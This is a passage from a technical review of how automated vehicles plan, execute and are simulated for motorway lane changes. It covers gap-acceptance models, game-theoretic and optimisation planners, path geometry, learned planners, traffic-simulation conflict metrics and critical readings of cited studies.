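Here v₀ is the speed the driver wants, a is the driver's normal acceleration and c is comfortable braking. The follower in the previous section wants to drive at 130 km/h, and a car at 100 km/h moves in 51 m ahead. With common values of 1 m/s² for a and 1.5 m/s² for c, the distance d is 161 m and the model predicts that the follower will brake at 10 m/s². MOBIL therefore rejects the gap, and would reject any gap below 80 m. Regulation 171 allows 51 m, although its braking limit of 3 m/s² looks stricter than MOBIL's 4 m/s². The results differ because the model assumes that the follower brakes early and hard to restore a comfortable distance. Another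 driver model would give a different result, so the reliability of MOBIL's safety test depends on its assumptions about the follower.

Those assumptions are hard to check. Lane changes are relatively rare in motorway data, as *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) points out, so models of them are hard to fit or validate. That paper sets the average braking limit at 4 m/s² without estimating it.

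The follower in MOBIL only reacts. In a real merge, the follower may close the gap or slow down on seeing the indicator, and the driver changing lanes then tries again or gives up. Game theory models this interaction by giving each driver a list of actions and a payoff for every combination of the drivers' actions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mandatory lane-changing decision and control method based on game theory*, built such a planner for a car that must reach the right-turn lane before a junction. The car can change lanes, hold its position or roll back to the middle of its lane, and the follower can accelerate or brake. For each of the car's three actions the planner works out which reply pays the follower better. It then picks the action whose expected reply leaves the car best off. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other answers. The car's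 payoff is:

payoff = (1 − β) × safety + β × space

The safety score is 1, its maximum, when the two cars are well apart sideways, and otherwise depends on the headway. The space score rises with the headway, from −1 at 0 s to 1 at 3 s, so at 0.9 s it is −0.4. The follower's space score is the negative of this, so closing up always raises it, and only the follower's safety score can make braking worthwhile. The follower's β, which measures how aggressive the driver is, determines which score outweighs the other.

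Human drivers try harder to change lanes as they near the last point where they may do so. The car's β also rises there, which gives safety less weight in the formula just when the car has the fewest options. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that the lane change must still satisfy safety constraints.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues connected the planner to a driving simulator in which a person drove the following car. Three people each drove several runs, and each lane change lasted about 5 to 8 seconds. Two drivers slowed down, and the automated car moved in. The third accelerated sharply at about 1.2 s, and the automated car abandoned the lane change at about 1.8 s and stayed in its lane. So the planner can respond both to drivers who yield and to drivers who don't. Three drivers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers call the test preliminary.

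In a larger test with no human drivers, Nour, Sarkar and Zaki (2026), in *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation*, simulated a 7 km stretch of the M50 motorway in Dublin with one of its four lanes closed for 1 km. Their planner samples possible 6-second paths for the merging car and the follower, and scores each pair of paths. Safety counts for 50% of the score, avoiding sudden braking for 30% and progress for 20%. The planner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which neither vehicle would do better by changing only its own path. Both vehicles follow their paths for 2 seconds, and then the planner repeats the process.

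Over ten pairs of simulations, the planner cut conflicts by 35 percent in traffic with Level 2 settings, from about 525 to 343 a minute. The share of time-to-collision values below 2 s fell from 28 to 6 percent. With Level 4 settings, conflicts hardly changed (288 against 286). The levels are only sets of parameters, and the "Level 4" cars keep shorter headways and cooperate more when others merge. They already made room for each other, so the planner made little difference. The reduction at Level 2 is also less impressive than it looks, because the planner moved both cars in each pair. No follower in the simulation could refuse its planned move, as the third driver did in the simulator.

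### Predicting the other vehicles

A planner needs to know where the leader, the follower and the original leader will be for as long as the lane change lasts. The simplest forecast is that everyone keeps their present speed. This works for a second or two, but the error grows with the square of the time:

forecast error = ½ × acceleration × time²

A follower that speeds up at a gentle 1 m/s² is 0.5 m ahead of its forecast position after 1 s, 4.5 m after 3 s and 12.5 m after 5 s.

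Learned predictors generate many possible trajectories instead of one. *TGLD* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a predictor in a game-theoretic planner for cars joining a motorway. The predictor takes the following car's motion, adds random variation and generates a set of trajectories. The software labels each trajectory as moving ahead, falling back or uncertain, and estimates the following driver's trust in the automated car as the share not labelled uncertain.

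"Predictability" would be a more accurate name for this "trust" score, because a driver who is certain to speed up and close the gap scores as high as one who is certain to make room. The score is still useful, because a planner can work around a driver who will certainly not yield.

Any of these forecasts can treat the follower's behaviour either as independent of what the car does or as a response to it. Planners that treat it as a response make a separate forecast for each plan the car might carry out. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a recent example. The choice matters most in dense traffic, where the follower may open a gap only in response to the car.

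### The path and how long it takes

The path has to begin and end with the car running straight along a lane. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Lane-Changing for Autonomous Vehicles*, write this as six conditions. The sideways position is 0 at the start and one lane width, w, at the end, and the sideways speed and acceleration are zero at both. Six conditions need six coefficients, which a fifth-degree (quintic) polynomial has. With s = t ÷ T, where T is the duration:

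y = w × (c₀ + c₁s + c₂s² + c₃s³ + c₄s⁴ + c₅s⁵)

The three conditions at the start make c₀, c₁ and c₂ zero. The three at the end give:

c₃ + c₄ + c₅ = 1 (the car has reached the new lane)

3c₃ + 4c₄ + 5c₅ = 0 (no sideways speed)

6c₃ + 12c₄ + 20c₅ = 0 (no sideways acceleration)

The only solution is 10, −15 and 6, so the path is:

y = w × (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

Of all paths that meet the six conditions, this one has the smallest total squared jerk, and so feels smooth. Differentiating twice gives the sideways acceleration:

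sideways acceleration = (w ÷ T²) × 60 × s × (1 − s) × (1 − 2s)

If the vehicle follows a fifth-degree polynomial path, its lateral acceleration peaks at 5.77 × w ÷ T², where w is the lane width and T is the duration of the lane change. It reaches this peak about a fifth of the way through, and again in the other direction about four-fifths of the way through. For a 3.5 m lane and a 5 s lane change, the peak is 0.8 m/s². To stay within Regulation 171's limit of 1.5 m/s², the lane change must take at least √(5.77 × 3.5 ÷ 1.5) = 3.7 s.

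The table shows how the duration of the lane change affects the car's exposure. The car is 1.8 m wide and travels at 100 km/h. It is passing a 2.5 m wide lorry travelling at 80 km/h, and the follower in the target lane is travelling at 130 km/h. The fifth column gives the gap to the follower that the car needs when it starts to drift in order to still have the legal minimum of 43 m when it reaches the line.

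| Duration | Peak sideways acceleration | Peak jerk | Time astride the line | Gap needed behind at the start | Distance closed on the lorry before clearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.2 m/s² | 7.8 m/s³ | 0.9 s | 52 m | 9 m |
| 3.7 s | 1.5 m/s² | 4.1 m/s³ | 1.1 s | 54 m | 12 m |
| 5 s | 0.8 m/s² | 1.7 m/s³ | 1.5 s | 57 m | 16 m |
| 7 s | 0.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s³ | 2.0 s | 63 m | 22 m |

A slow lane change is comfortable, but the car blocks two lanes for longer and needs more room behind and in front. Shortening the manoeuvre from 5 s to 3.7 s reduces the gap needed behind by only 3 m and nearly doubles the sideways acceleration. A quick lane change also gives other drivers less warning. The car's side reaches the line after about 35 percent of the manoeuvre, which is 1.8 s into a 5 s lane change and 1.1 s into a 3 s one. A driver who needs 1.5 s to notice and respond would not yet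 have begun to slow down when the car making the 3 s change reached the line. In every row of the table, the car spends little time astride the line because it moves sideways fastest as it crosses, at 1.3 m/s in the 5 s case.

The curve takes no account of traffic. Bai and colleagues split it into two quintics joined at a switching time, which lets the planner set the car's sideways position, speed and acceleration at a point in the middle, such as the crossing of the line. They then choose the coefficients by minimising a cost:

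cost = λ₁ × total squared jerk + λ₂ × total of (limit − time to collision)²

The second term applies only when time to collision is below the limit. It penalizes close approaches but does not forbid them, so the planner can still choose a path with a low time to collision if the path is smooth enough.

They report that time to collision stayed above the chosen limit in all 45 simulated scenarios, but also that it was below 3 s in 42 percent of time steps, down from 64 percent. Both can be true only if the limit was under 3 s in those time steps. The headline rise in the smallest gap, from 8.75 m to 19.53 m, comes from a crossroads where the comparison car drove straight on without avoiding anyone. The cut in manoeuvre time from 13 s to 8 s is between two settings of the same planner, and the faster one had more than twice the average curvature.

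The methods differ less in the lane-change comparison. The new method kept more than 10 m from the car ahead, while some of the older curves came within 9.5 m of it. The simulated human drivers either copied the planner's path with a delay or replayed recordings, so they could not react to a cut-in. This weakness matters for much of the simulation evidence.

### Planning under constraints

Model predictive control includes the traffic in the calculation from the start. At each step the software uses a model of the car to simulate the next few seconds and searches for the steering and acceleration that give the lowest cost:

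cost = sum over the horizon of (deviation from the desired path and speed)² + (steering and acceleration effort)²

The search may consider only plans that the car can physically follow and that keep clear of the forecast positions of other vehicles. The car carries out the first fraction of a second of the best plan, and then the software searches again using new measurements. Frequent replanning corrects small errors before they build up.

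Any plan the solver finds satisfies every limit up to the end of the horizon, provided that the forecasts are right, but it can still lead to danger soon afterwards. For example, a planner might have a 3 s horizon and forbid only contact. If the car enters a lane at 100 km/h with a follower 51 m behind at 160 km/h, the follower closes 50 m in 3 s, so the planner accepts the plan with only 1 m of gap left. A following driver who reacts after 1.4 s would have to brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a crash. Designers prevent this by requiring the plan to end in a safe state, such as one that satisfies a gap formula.

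The solver can also fail to find any plan, for instance when the leader brakes while the follower closes in, and the car then needs a fallback. The search is difficult even when a plan exists, because passing ahead of a vehicle and merging behind it are separate solutions, and gradually changing one into the other would pass through plans that collide with the vehicle. A solver that starts near one solution may never find the other.

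Many designs plan a path first and then follow it. The method in *Hierarchical secure trajectory planning for cooperative mandatory lane changes* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) generates candidate paths from quintic polynomials, picks the best one within the collision and road limits, and uses model predictive control to follow it. In simulations, this kept average speeds high and steady, and an adjustable safety boundary raised the success rate in complex traffic. However, the cars in the study are connected and cooperate with each other, which most human-driven cars cannot do.

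Other planners model risk as a quantity that varies with position. In *Safe Autonomous Lane Changing*, Lu, Lin and Tian (2025) surround each vehicle with a risk field that is strongest at the vehicle and weakens with distance. A second component, which depends on the difference in speed, makes the risk extend further on one side of the vehicle than on the other. The planner's cost function includes the total risk along the path.

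A car guided only by risk fields can get stuck in a low-risk spot between two high-risk areas and never reach the target lane, even when there is a good gap just beyond. Risk fields also don't rule out a collision, since enough progress can outweigh the risk. Lu, Lin and Tian therefore add a hard limit. They grow a rectangle around the car's position at each moment until it meets another vehicle or a physical limit, and they require the path to stay inside. The region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it never leaves it, and this makes the search much faster. A straight boundary with a safety margin separates the region from every other vehicle. The planner recalculates ten times a second.

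The guarantee covers only the positions that the planner forecasts. If a vehicle moves differently, the rectangle is wrong until the next update. In dense traffic the rectangle may not reach into the target lane, in which case the car stays in its current lane.

In the paper's simulations, this planner and a polynomial planner had no collisions, while three other methods crashed in 6.5 to 8.6 percent of runs. This planner also finished the lane change in 2.84 s and 28.6 m, against 7 to 11 s and 42 to 58 m for the rest. The comparison of times is doubtful, because its average sideways speed of 0.40 m/s would move a car only 1.1 m in 2.84 s, less than a third of a lane. If the car did cross a full 3.5 m lane in that time, even the quintic path would need a peak sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s², well over the limit in Regulation 171. The other planners also drove more slowly, at about 5.4 m/s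 against 10 m/s.

Lu, Lin and Tian also compared their method with model predictive control in a simulated roundabout. Their method stayed above the required distance, while model predictive control sometimes fell to that distance or below it. The team designed the scenario and used its own version of model predictive control.

### Learned planners

In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to drive by practising in a simulator instead of following written rules. It receives rewards for progress and comfort and a large penalty for a crash, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. A common design, the deep Q-network, estimates the total future reward of each action, such as staying in lane or moving left, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate.

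Reinforcement learning optimises the average outcome, so it weighs the penalty for a crash against the penalty for delay. If a collision loses 1,000 points and each second behind a lorry loses 1, the best policy will take an unacceptable risk to avoid a 3 s wait, accepting a gap with a 1 in 500 chance of a crash because the expected loss is only 2 points. A much larger crash penalty discourages this, but a network that has had few successful lane changes may then learn to stay in its lane.

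The result also depends on the simulated drivers. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a merging planner that trains a deep Q-network among drivers with different depths of reasoning. In such a scheme, the simplest drivers ignore everyone else, the next kind respond to the simplest, and so on. This variety makes it harder for the network to rely on one driver behavior, such as the following car always braking.

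End-to-end networks turn camera images into a path or steering commands, without separate modules for prediction and decision-making. Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system has worked this way since 2024. Developers train these networks largely on recorded human driving, so they learn to do what a person did in a similar scene. They have no explicit gap rule unless developers add one.

Imitation works best in situations that the recordings cover. Good drivers seldom get into bad positions, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. A small error can take the car into a situation that is rare in the recordings, where the next error is likely to be larger. Lane changes are also scarce in motorway data, which adds to the problem. *A review of vehicle lane change decisions in human–machine mixed driving environments* lists heavy dependence on data among the main weaknesses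 of current decision models.

Lu, Lin and Tian object that neither kind of network offers a guarantee for the worst case, and that a network may choose a hazardous action when traffic differs from its training. Engineers often respond with a hybrid, in which the network chooses the manoeuvre and a conventional optimiser computes the path, or a separate checker overrides the network when its plan looks unsafe. Any guarantee then comes from the checker and is limited by its forecasts and horizon. If the network keeps proposing a lane change that the checker keeps blocking, the car may signal, cancel and signal again, which gives the follower no useful information.

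### Tracking the path and abandoning it

A car never follows its planned path exactly, because the steering responds late and wind or a sloping road pushes the car sideways. A car 1.8 m wide centered in a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m to spare on each side. The controller measures how far the car is from the path and how far its heading differs from the path's direction, and steers to reduce both.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues combine the two errors into one and keep it within set limits both during the manoeuvre and at the end. The controller resets the error each time the planner produces a new path, so that a change of plan does not cause a jerk at the wheel. In their three test conditions, the lateral error was smaller and settled faster than with a standard controller of the same type.

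While the car changes lanes, the software repeats the gap calculation with the latest measurements. If the follower speeds up, the leader brakes or a vehicle appears from behind a lorry, the software has to decide whether to finish or go back. The planner by Wang, Zhang and colleagues can stop the car's sideways movement and wait, or return the car to the middle of its original lane if the other vehicle comes too close.

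The faster the car is moving sideways, the earlier it must turn back. On the 5 s path, the car's side reaches the line after 1.8 s, at a sideways speed of 1.1 m/s. If the car then steers back with a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s², it takes 0.7 s to stop moving sideways and goes 0.4 m into the target lane. To stay out of that lane, it must start steering back within about 1.5 s of starting the lane change.

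In the simulator test, the car decided to abort at 1.8 s, 0.6 s after the driver accelerated. On this path, a car that decided to abort at that moment would have been slightly over the line.

After the halfway point of a lane change, going back usually takes longer than finishing. From halfway, the car needs 2.5 s to finish. To return, it must stop its sideways movement and then travel 2.3 m back, which takes nearly 4 s within the same acceleration limit. If the follower is closing fast, it may be better to speed up and complete the lane change, as long as the leader is far enough ahead. A planner that always treats aborting as safe will sometimes leave the car exposed for longer.

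### The car that never finds a gap

A planner that allows for everything other drivers could do will avoid every lane-change collision by never changing lanes, even if nobody programmed it to stay in its lane.

The busy lane from the previous section has about 51 m of clear road between vehicles. A cautious planner allows for the leader to brake at 2 m/s² and the follower to accelerate at 2 m/s² throughout a 5 s lane change. Each could then take 25 m from the gap, leaving 1 m, so the planner finds no usable gap in traffic that people merge into every day. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes it for robots moving through crowds, and *INTERACT* (2026), a paper on an interactive planner for cars, cites that work.

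An automated car that does not change lanes on an open motorway loses some time behind a lorry. On a slip road, it may reach the end and stop, and then it has to join fast traffic from a standstill. Drivers behind it also have to react to a car that slows down for no visible reason.

The remedy is to forecast how the follower will respond to the car's own movement. If the follower slows at 1 m/s² for 5 s, the gap ends up 12.5 m longer than if it had held its speed. This is dangerous if the planner relies on the extra space and the follower does not slow. Suppose the two cars start at the same speed, 7.5 m apart, and the planner expects the gap to grow to 20 m. If the follower holds its speed, the gap stays at 7.5 m. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², the cars collide within 5 s.

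A careful planner therefore tests whether the follower will yield before it commits to the lane change. The car signals, perhaps moves towards the line within its own lane, and continues only if the follower makes room. The game-theory survey describes a planner that chooses actions partly to learn about the human driver's state. This planner also predicts the driver's best response and uses that prediction to influence what the driver does.

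An automated vehicle's influence on other drivers needs a limit. A planner that scores only its own progress will favor pushing in, since most drivers brake to avoid a crash. MOBIL's politeness factor and the braking term used by Nour and colleagues lower the score of a lane change to account for some of its effect on the follower.

Pan and colleagues studied this balance with 36 drivers in a simulator, half of them aggressive and half defensive. An automated car signalled to join the motorway ahead of the participant, who could yield or not. The minimum headway was longest with defensive drivers who trusted the car, at a median of 2.4 s. With defensive drivers who had little trust in it, the headway once fell to 0.84 s, which suggests that a cautious driver who is unsure about the car can be harder for it to deal with than an aggressive one.

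They then compared the planner with a version that did not estimate trust, in identical simulated merges. Estimating trust raised the average speed from 11–13 m/s to 13–15 m/s and made the ride smoother. The smallest headway did not change significantly, and there were no collisions. The car therefore became less hesitant without a measurable loss of safety, but a few dozen merges are far too few to detect a small rise in crash risk.

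Regulation 171 does not take such predictions into account, so an approved car that expects the follower to yield still has to wait until the full legal gap has opened.

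## Simulated traffic

The simulations in the previous section put one planner among a few other cars. A traffic simulation runs hundreds or thousands of vehicles along the same road, some of them automated. Researchers use it to study lane-change safety when a quarter or three-quarters of the cars are automated, since no motorway carries such a mix yet.

### Building a simulation

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Collision Risk in Mixed Traffic Flow*, simulated a 640 m stretch of the US-101 motorway in California with five lanes, an entry slip road and an exit slip road. They based the flow on traffic recorded there between 7:50 and 8:35 one morning.

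Each vehicle needs a car-following model, which sets how it speeds up and brakes behind the vehicle ahead. The human drivers in this study follow the Intelligent Driver Model from the previous section and have a desired headway of 1.5 s. The automated cars follow formulas that researchers in Berkeley fitted to test vehicles. A connected automated car, which receives the speed and acceleration of the car ahead by radio, keeps a headway of 0.6 s. An automated car that relies on its own sensors keeps 1.1 s.

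Traffic simulations use a lane-change model, commonly MOBIL, to determine which cars change lanes and when. *Exploring Sustainable Lane-Change Behaviours* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) adds a "pressure" term to MOBIL that grows as a car nears the last point where it can still change lanes and as traffic gets denser. The paper's results are travel times and delays, which don't directly measure safety.

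The researchers then give each type of vehicle a reaction time, choose what share of the vehicles will be automated, and place those vehicles at random in the traffic. They usually repeat the run several times before moving on to the next share, because the random order affects the result.

The output of a traffic simulation is a count of conflicts. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding Attack* (2026), which simulates an attack on cars' radio links, uses a typical definition of a rear-end conflict as a time to collision below 1.5 s at a closing speed above 2 m/s. Without the speed condition, two cars in a queue closing at 1 m/s would count as a conflict once they were less than 1.5 m apart. The study divides the count by the total time that vehicles spent in the area, because a busier run would produce more conflicts anyway.

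The automated cars in these models generally have no driver who could step in, so the results apply to driverless cars, or to Level 2 cars whose drivers never intervene.

### How the assumed reaction time fixes the result

All of these parts are assumptions, and the reaction time usually matters most, as a short hand calculation shows.

Take 1,000 cut-ins in which the car moves in at 100 km/h ahead of a follower at 130 km/h, with gaps spread evenly between 10 and 50 m. The follower waits out its reaction time and then brakes at 3 m/s². A conflict is a time to collision that drops below 1.5 s at any moment:

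conflict if gap < 8.33 × reaction time + 11.6 + 3.4

The first two terms are the reaction distance and the braking distance from the gap rule. The last term is the gap that must remain when the speeds match. Time to collision is lowest partway through the braking, and it stays above 1.5 s only if this final gap is at least 3 × 1.5² ÷ 2 = 3.4 m.

| Follower's reaction time | Gap below which a conflict occurs | Conflicts per 1,000 cut-ins | Compared with 1.5 s |
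|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 19.1 m | 228 | −48% |
| 1.0 s | 23.3 m | 332 | −24% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4 m | 436 | 0 |
| 2.0 s | 31.6 m | 540 | +24% |

If human drivers react in 1.5 s, replacing every human follower with an automated car that reacts in 1 s removes a quarter of the conflicts in the same traffic, and a car that reacts in 0.5 s removes nearly half. If a cautious system takes 2 s to confirm that the other car is changing lanes, automation makes the road more dangerous. Raising the conflict threshold from 1.5 s to 3 s lowers the reduction for cars that react in 0.5 s from 48 to 30 percent.

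The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study on Automated Vehicles in Munich, Germany* (2025) summarises a simulation of a city network. There were about 25 percent fewer conflicts when every vehicle was automated than when every vehicle was human-driven, which the summary attributes to the automated vehicles' fast reactions. That explanation is probably right, but it largely repeats what the simulation assumed. The figure may be about right if real automated cars react as fast as the modelled ones, but the simulation provides no evidence that they do.

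Simulation is much better for measuring the effect of a given delay, because it can put two designs of automated car into identical traffic, which is very hard to do on a road. Suppose one design responds as soon as another car starts to cut in, and the other waits until that car crosses the line. In the 5 s lane change from the previous section, the car's side reaches the line after 1.8 s, so waiting for the crossing is equivalent to 1.8 s of extra reaction time, or 15 m of gap at a closing speed of 30 km/h.

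### Lost radio links and the share of automated vehicles

Zhang and colleagues varied the share of connected automated cars from 0 to 100 percent and accounted for lost communication links. A connected car behind a human-driven one receives no data from that car, so it has to rely on its own sensors. Collision risk rose by an average of 15 percent at shares between 40 and 60 percent and fell again at higher shares.

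Much of that pattern follows from counting pairs of cars. If a fraction p of the cars are connected and the order is random, then:

fraction of all cars with a lost link = p × (1 − p)

In a randomly ordered stream, automated cars directly behind a human driver, and so without a link to the car ahead, make up 16 percent of all cars when the automated share is 20 percent, 25 percent when it is 50 percent, and 16 percent again when it is 80 percent. If losing the link makes a car a risk, the middle range is therefore the worst. Grouping the automated cars changes these figures. If ten automated cars are scattered through an evenly mixed stream, about five of them will follow a human driver, but if they travel in one group, only the first will. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) similarly finds that, in a single lane without lane changes, the effect of the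 automated share depends on how much the automated vehicles cluster and on their speed, and is not always positive.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which vehicle's lost link raises the risk of a lane change most. Risk was highest when the follower in the target lane had lost its link, lower when the lane-changing vehicle had, and lowest when the vehicle behind it in the original lane had. This ranking seems more reliable than the 15 percent figure, because it would hold under moderate changes to the assumed reaction times and headways.

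When half the cars were connected, time to collision and two other measures fell by more than 77 percent as the simulated reaction time rose from 0 to 3 s. The share of connected cars mattered a lot when reactions were quick but little when they took 3 s.

When most cars were connected, reaction time hardly affected the risk, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to cooperation. This is hard to reconcile with the simulation settings. At 72 km/h, a headway of 0.6 s is 12 m, and a couple of metres of standstill distance brings the gap to about 14 m. If the leader brakes at 3 m/s² and the follower does not react for 3 s, the gap shrinks by 13.5 m.

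Two other settings affect the comparison. The simulated human drivers can never brake harder than 2.8 m/s², although real drivers can reach 7 or 8 m/s² on a dry road, so human drivers look worse than they should. The formula for connected cars was built for steady following. With the study's values, a connected car doing 72 km/h that ends up 20 m behind a car doing 54 km/h would at first speed up, because the gap is larger than its 14 m target.

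### A combined risk index

Most of the conflict measures in these studies cover only the lengthwise direction. Zhang and colleagues built an index that adds the sideways one. Its lengthwise part is:

lengthwise risk = 0.4 × (desired gap − gap) ÷ desired gap + 0.6 × closing speed ÷ follower's speed

Either term is set to zero if it would be negative. The sideways part has the same form, with weights of 0.6 for the shortfall in sideways distance and 0.4 for the difference in sideways speed. The total is a weighted average of the two parts, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on the lengthwise part.

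In the first section's cut-in, a car at 100 km/h has a 30 m gap behind it. The lengthwise part of the index is 0.13 if the follower is travelling at 100 km/h, 0.27 at 120 km/h and 0.37 at 140 km/h. Time to collision is infinite in the first case, but the index is still above zero because the follower is 14 m closer than a driver would like. This makes the index better than time to collision for lane changes, where the two cars often have similar speeds and little space between them.

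Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by judgement, using plots rather than crash data to find values at which neither distance nor speed dominated. They set the danger threshold at 0.49 by matching the index to a time to collision of 2 s. As printed, the formula for whole traffic streams is wrong for the index. It counts the moments when a measure is below its threshold, which works for time to collision, but the index rises with danger, so the formula would count the safe moments.

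In *Real-Time Lane Change Risk Estimation Using Extended Lane Change Risk Index*, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2026) combine the time a car is exposed to a possible crash and the severity of that crash into one index. The index did well in most simulated everyday situations, but it could be less accurate at very large differences in speed, when a motorway lane change most needs a warning.

### Cooperation and very short gaps

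Radio links also let cars make room for one another. In Florida International University's *Application of Digital Twins for Testing Connectivity, Automation, and Cooperation Applications* (2026), one automated car had to leave a lane closed by roadworks. With 1,000 vehicles an hour in each lane, it joined human-driven traffic with an average of 37 m ahead of it and 64 m behind. When it joined the middle of a cooperating platoon, it had 10 m ahead and 14 m behind. At the speed of that merge, about 60 km/h, Regulation 171 would require at least 17 m behind.

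The university reports a time to collision of 0.90 s for the platoon case and recommends that the software reject such gaps. That figure looks more like the headway, which was 0.85 s, than a time to collision. The two cars' speeds differed by only about 0.7 m/s at the end, and at that rate a 14 m gap would take 20 s to close.

The short gap ahead is still a problem because the headway was only 0.5 s. If the leader brakes to a standstill and the car brakes equally hard, the car must start braking within half a second to avoid a collision. It can do that if it receives a radio warning, but may not if its link has just failed. *FORESEE* (2026), a model of cooperative lane changes, simulates both the traffic and the radio network, including lost messages. Its cooperative strategy still benefited traffic when only half the vehicles had radios.

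Automated cars without radios have to choose between caution and traffic flow. Ioannou and Monteiro (2022), in *Highway Safety and Traffic Flow Analysis of Mixed traffic*, define risk by how far, and for how long, a car's gap falls short of what it would need if the vehicle ahead braked in the worst way. Their automated car keeps a safe distance from the vehicles ahead in both lanes until the lane change is over. In the commercial simulator VISSIM, they varied the amount of traffic, the share of each type of car and the risk that the cars would accept.

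Automated cars that accepted no risk could hold up traffic, and they had to accept a small amount to match the flow that human drivers achieve. Connected cars could match it without accepting any risk. In mixed traffic, the safety of the highway as a whole improved significantly only when a high share of vehicles was automated. This is probably partly because, when a random 20 percent of vehicles are automated, 64 percent of neighbouring pairs contain no automated car.

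### Steering out of a cut-in

Simulation also lets researchers study near-crashes that are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to stage. In Regulation 157's models, a careful driver can only brake. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, extended one of these models so that the driver could also swerve into another lane, and tested it in the regulation's critical scenarios. This made the benchmark more demanding, because a driver who can steer can avoid more crashes. The difference was greatest when the two vehicles had very different speeds.

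The reason is that braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed, while a swerve takes about the same time at any speed. A driver who brakes needs the reaction distance plus the braking distance. For a driver who steers, the sum is:

gap needed to steer = closing speed × (reaction time + time to clear the other car)

Moving 2 m sideways at 4 m/s² takes 1 s. With a reaction time of 0.75 s and braking at 6 m/s², a follower closing at 30 km/h needs 12 m to avoid a collision by braking and 15 m by steering. At 90 km/h it needs 71 m by braking and 44 m by steering. The two distances are equal at 43 km/h.

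The time to clear is uncertain. An earlier paper from the Centre's researchers, *Towards Bi-Dimensional driver models for automated driving system safety requirements* (2023), models the swerve as full sideways acceleration one way and then the other, with a limit on jerk, and checks its predicted minimum time against other models. A real car needs time to build up sideways acceleration, so 1 s is optimistic.

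Swerving to avoid a cut-in helps only if the next lane is free. The swerving car is itself changing lanes, and its new follower gets no 3 s indicator warning and perhaps none of the 51 m that an ordinary lane change would have left. A benchmark that credits steering therefore has to check the next lane too, because a system could otherwise pass by moving the danger there.

### Replayed traffic

Researchers can simulate traffic without modelling human drivers by replaying recorded traffic. They replace one car with the automated vehicle, and every other car repeats its recorded path. The speeds and gaps are realistic because they come from real traffic, but the recorded cars cannot respond to the automated vehicle.

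Replaying recorded traffic can make an automated car look less safe than it is, because the recorded cars don't react to it. Suppose the automated car brakes at 1 m/s² for 4 s where the recorded driver held a steady speed. It is then 8 m further back than the car it replaced, but the car behind repeats its recorded motion. If that car was following at 7 m, the simulation shows a crash that any attentive driver would have avoided.

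Replay can also make the automated car look better than it is. Suppose the recorded follower slowed down to let a human driver in. The automated car that takes that driver's place gets the same gap, even if it never signalled. A planner that relies on people yielding will do well in this test, which cannot show what happens when somebody refuses. Once a lane change begins, the simulated car diverges further from the recording every second, so the results become less meaningful as the test runs longer.

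The method is fairer when the automated car is the one behind, because the driver who cuts in has mostly committed to the manoeuvre and the test is whether the follower can avoid a crash over the next few seconds. Mattas and colleagues used the highD recordings in this way to compare the models for Regulation 157. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (Raiyn, 2025) also uses cut-ins from highD. Its system checks the sideways distance, the gap and the time needed to stop, and slows the follower if the checks fail. Even here, the recorded driver cannot see the follower coming and move back.

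### Checking simulations against crashes

A simulation that produces realistic traffic jams can still produce unrealistic near-misses, because researchers developed most car-following models to reproduce traffic flow. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested how much this affects crash predictions at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated an hour of the morning peak five times at each junction, extrapolated from the near-misses to estimate crashes per year, and compared the estimates with police records for 2021 to 2023.

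A standard rule-based model with default settings matched the traffic volumes but gave no usable crash prediction at any junction, and the Intelligent Driver Model did no better. Earlier studies succeeded with the same kind of model, but only after fitting it to trajectories recorded at the junctions they studied. This calibration makes the simulated near-misses, and therefore the crash estimates, more accurate, but it cannot be done for a road that has not been built.

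Liu and colleagues then tried a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries, without fitting it to Leeds. The simulated times to collision were much closer to field data from other junctions. The model's predictions were within the statistical margin of the real crash rate at all five junctions, but at only three when the researchers pooled the five runs.

This result is encouraging but easy to overrate. The junctions had between one and eight recorded crashes in three years, so the margins are wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have scored five out of five. The learned model's own simulated crashes were useless as a forecast. They implied 47,304 a year at a junction that has fewer than three, and none at three others. The rule-based models produced no crashes, because their rules keep cars apart. The study did not separate lane-change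 crashes from other types.

Simulation cannot yet predict an absolute crash rate, and doing so is harder for automated vehicles than in Leeds. Researchers can calibrate simulated human drivers against recordings of today's roads, but there are no recordings of a motorway where half the cars are automated.

People may also drive differently around automated vehicles, but Zhang and colleagues' simulation gives human drivers the same desired headway of 1.5 s whether they are surrounded by automated cars or by none. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports a driving-simulator study of 63 people in which following distance depended on the share of automated trucks nearby. The rate of rear-end conflicts, about 3 per 100 km, did not measurably change with that share.

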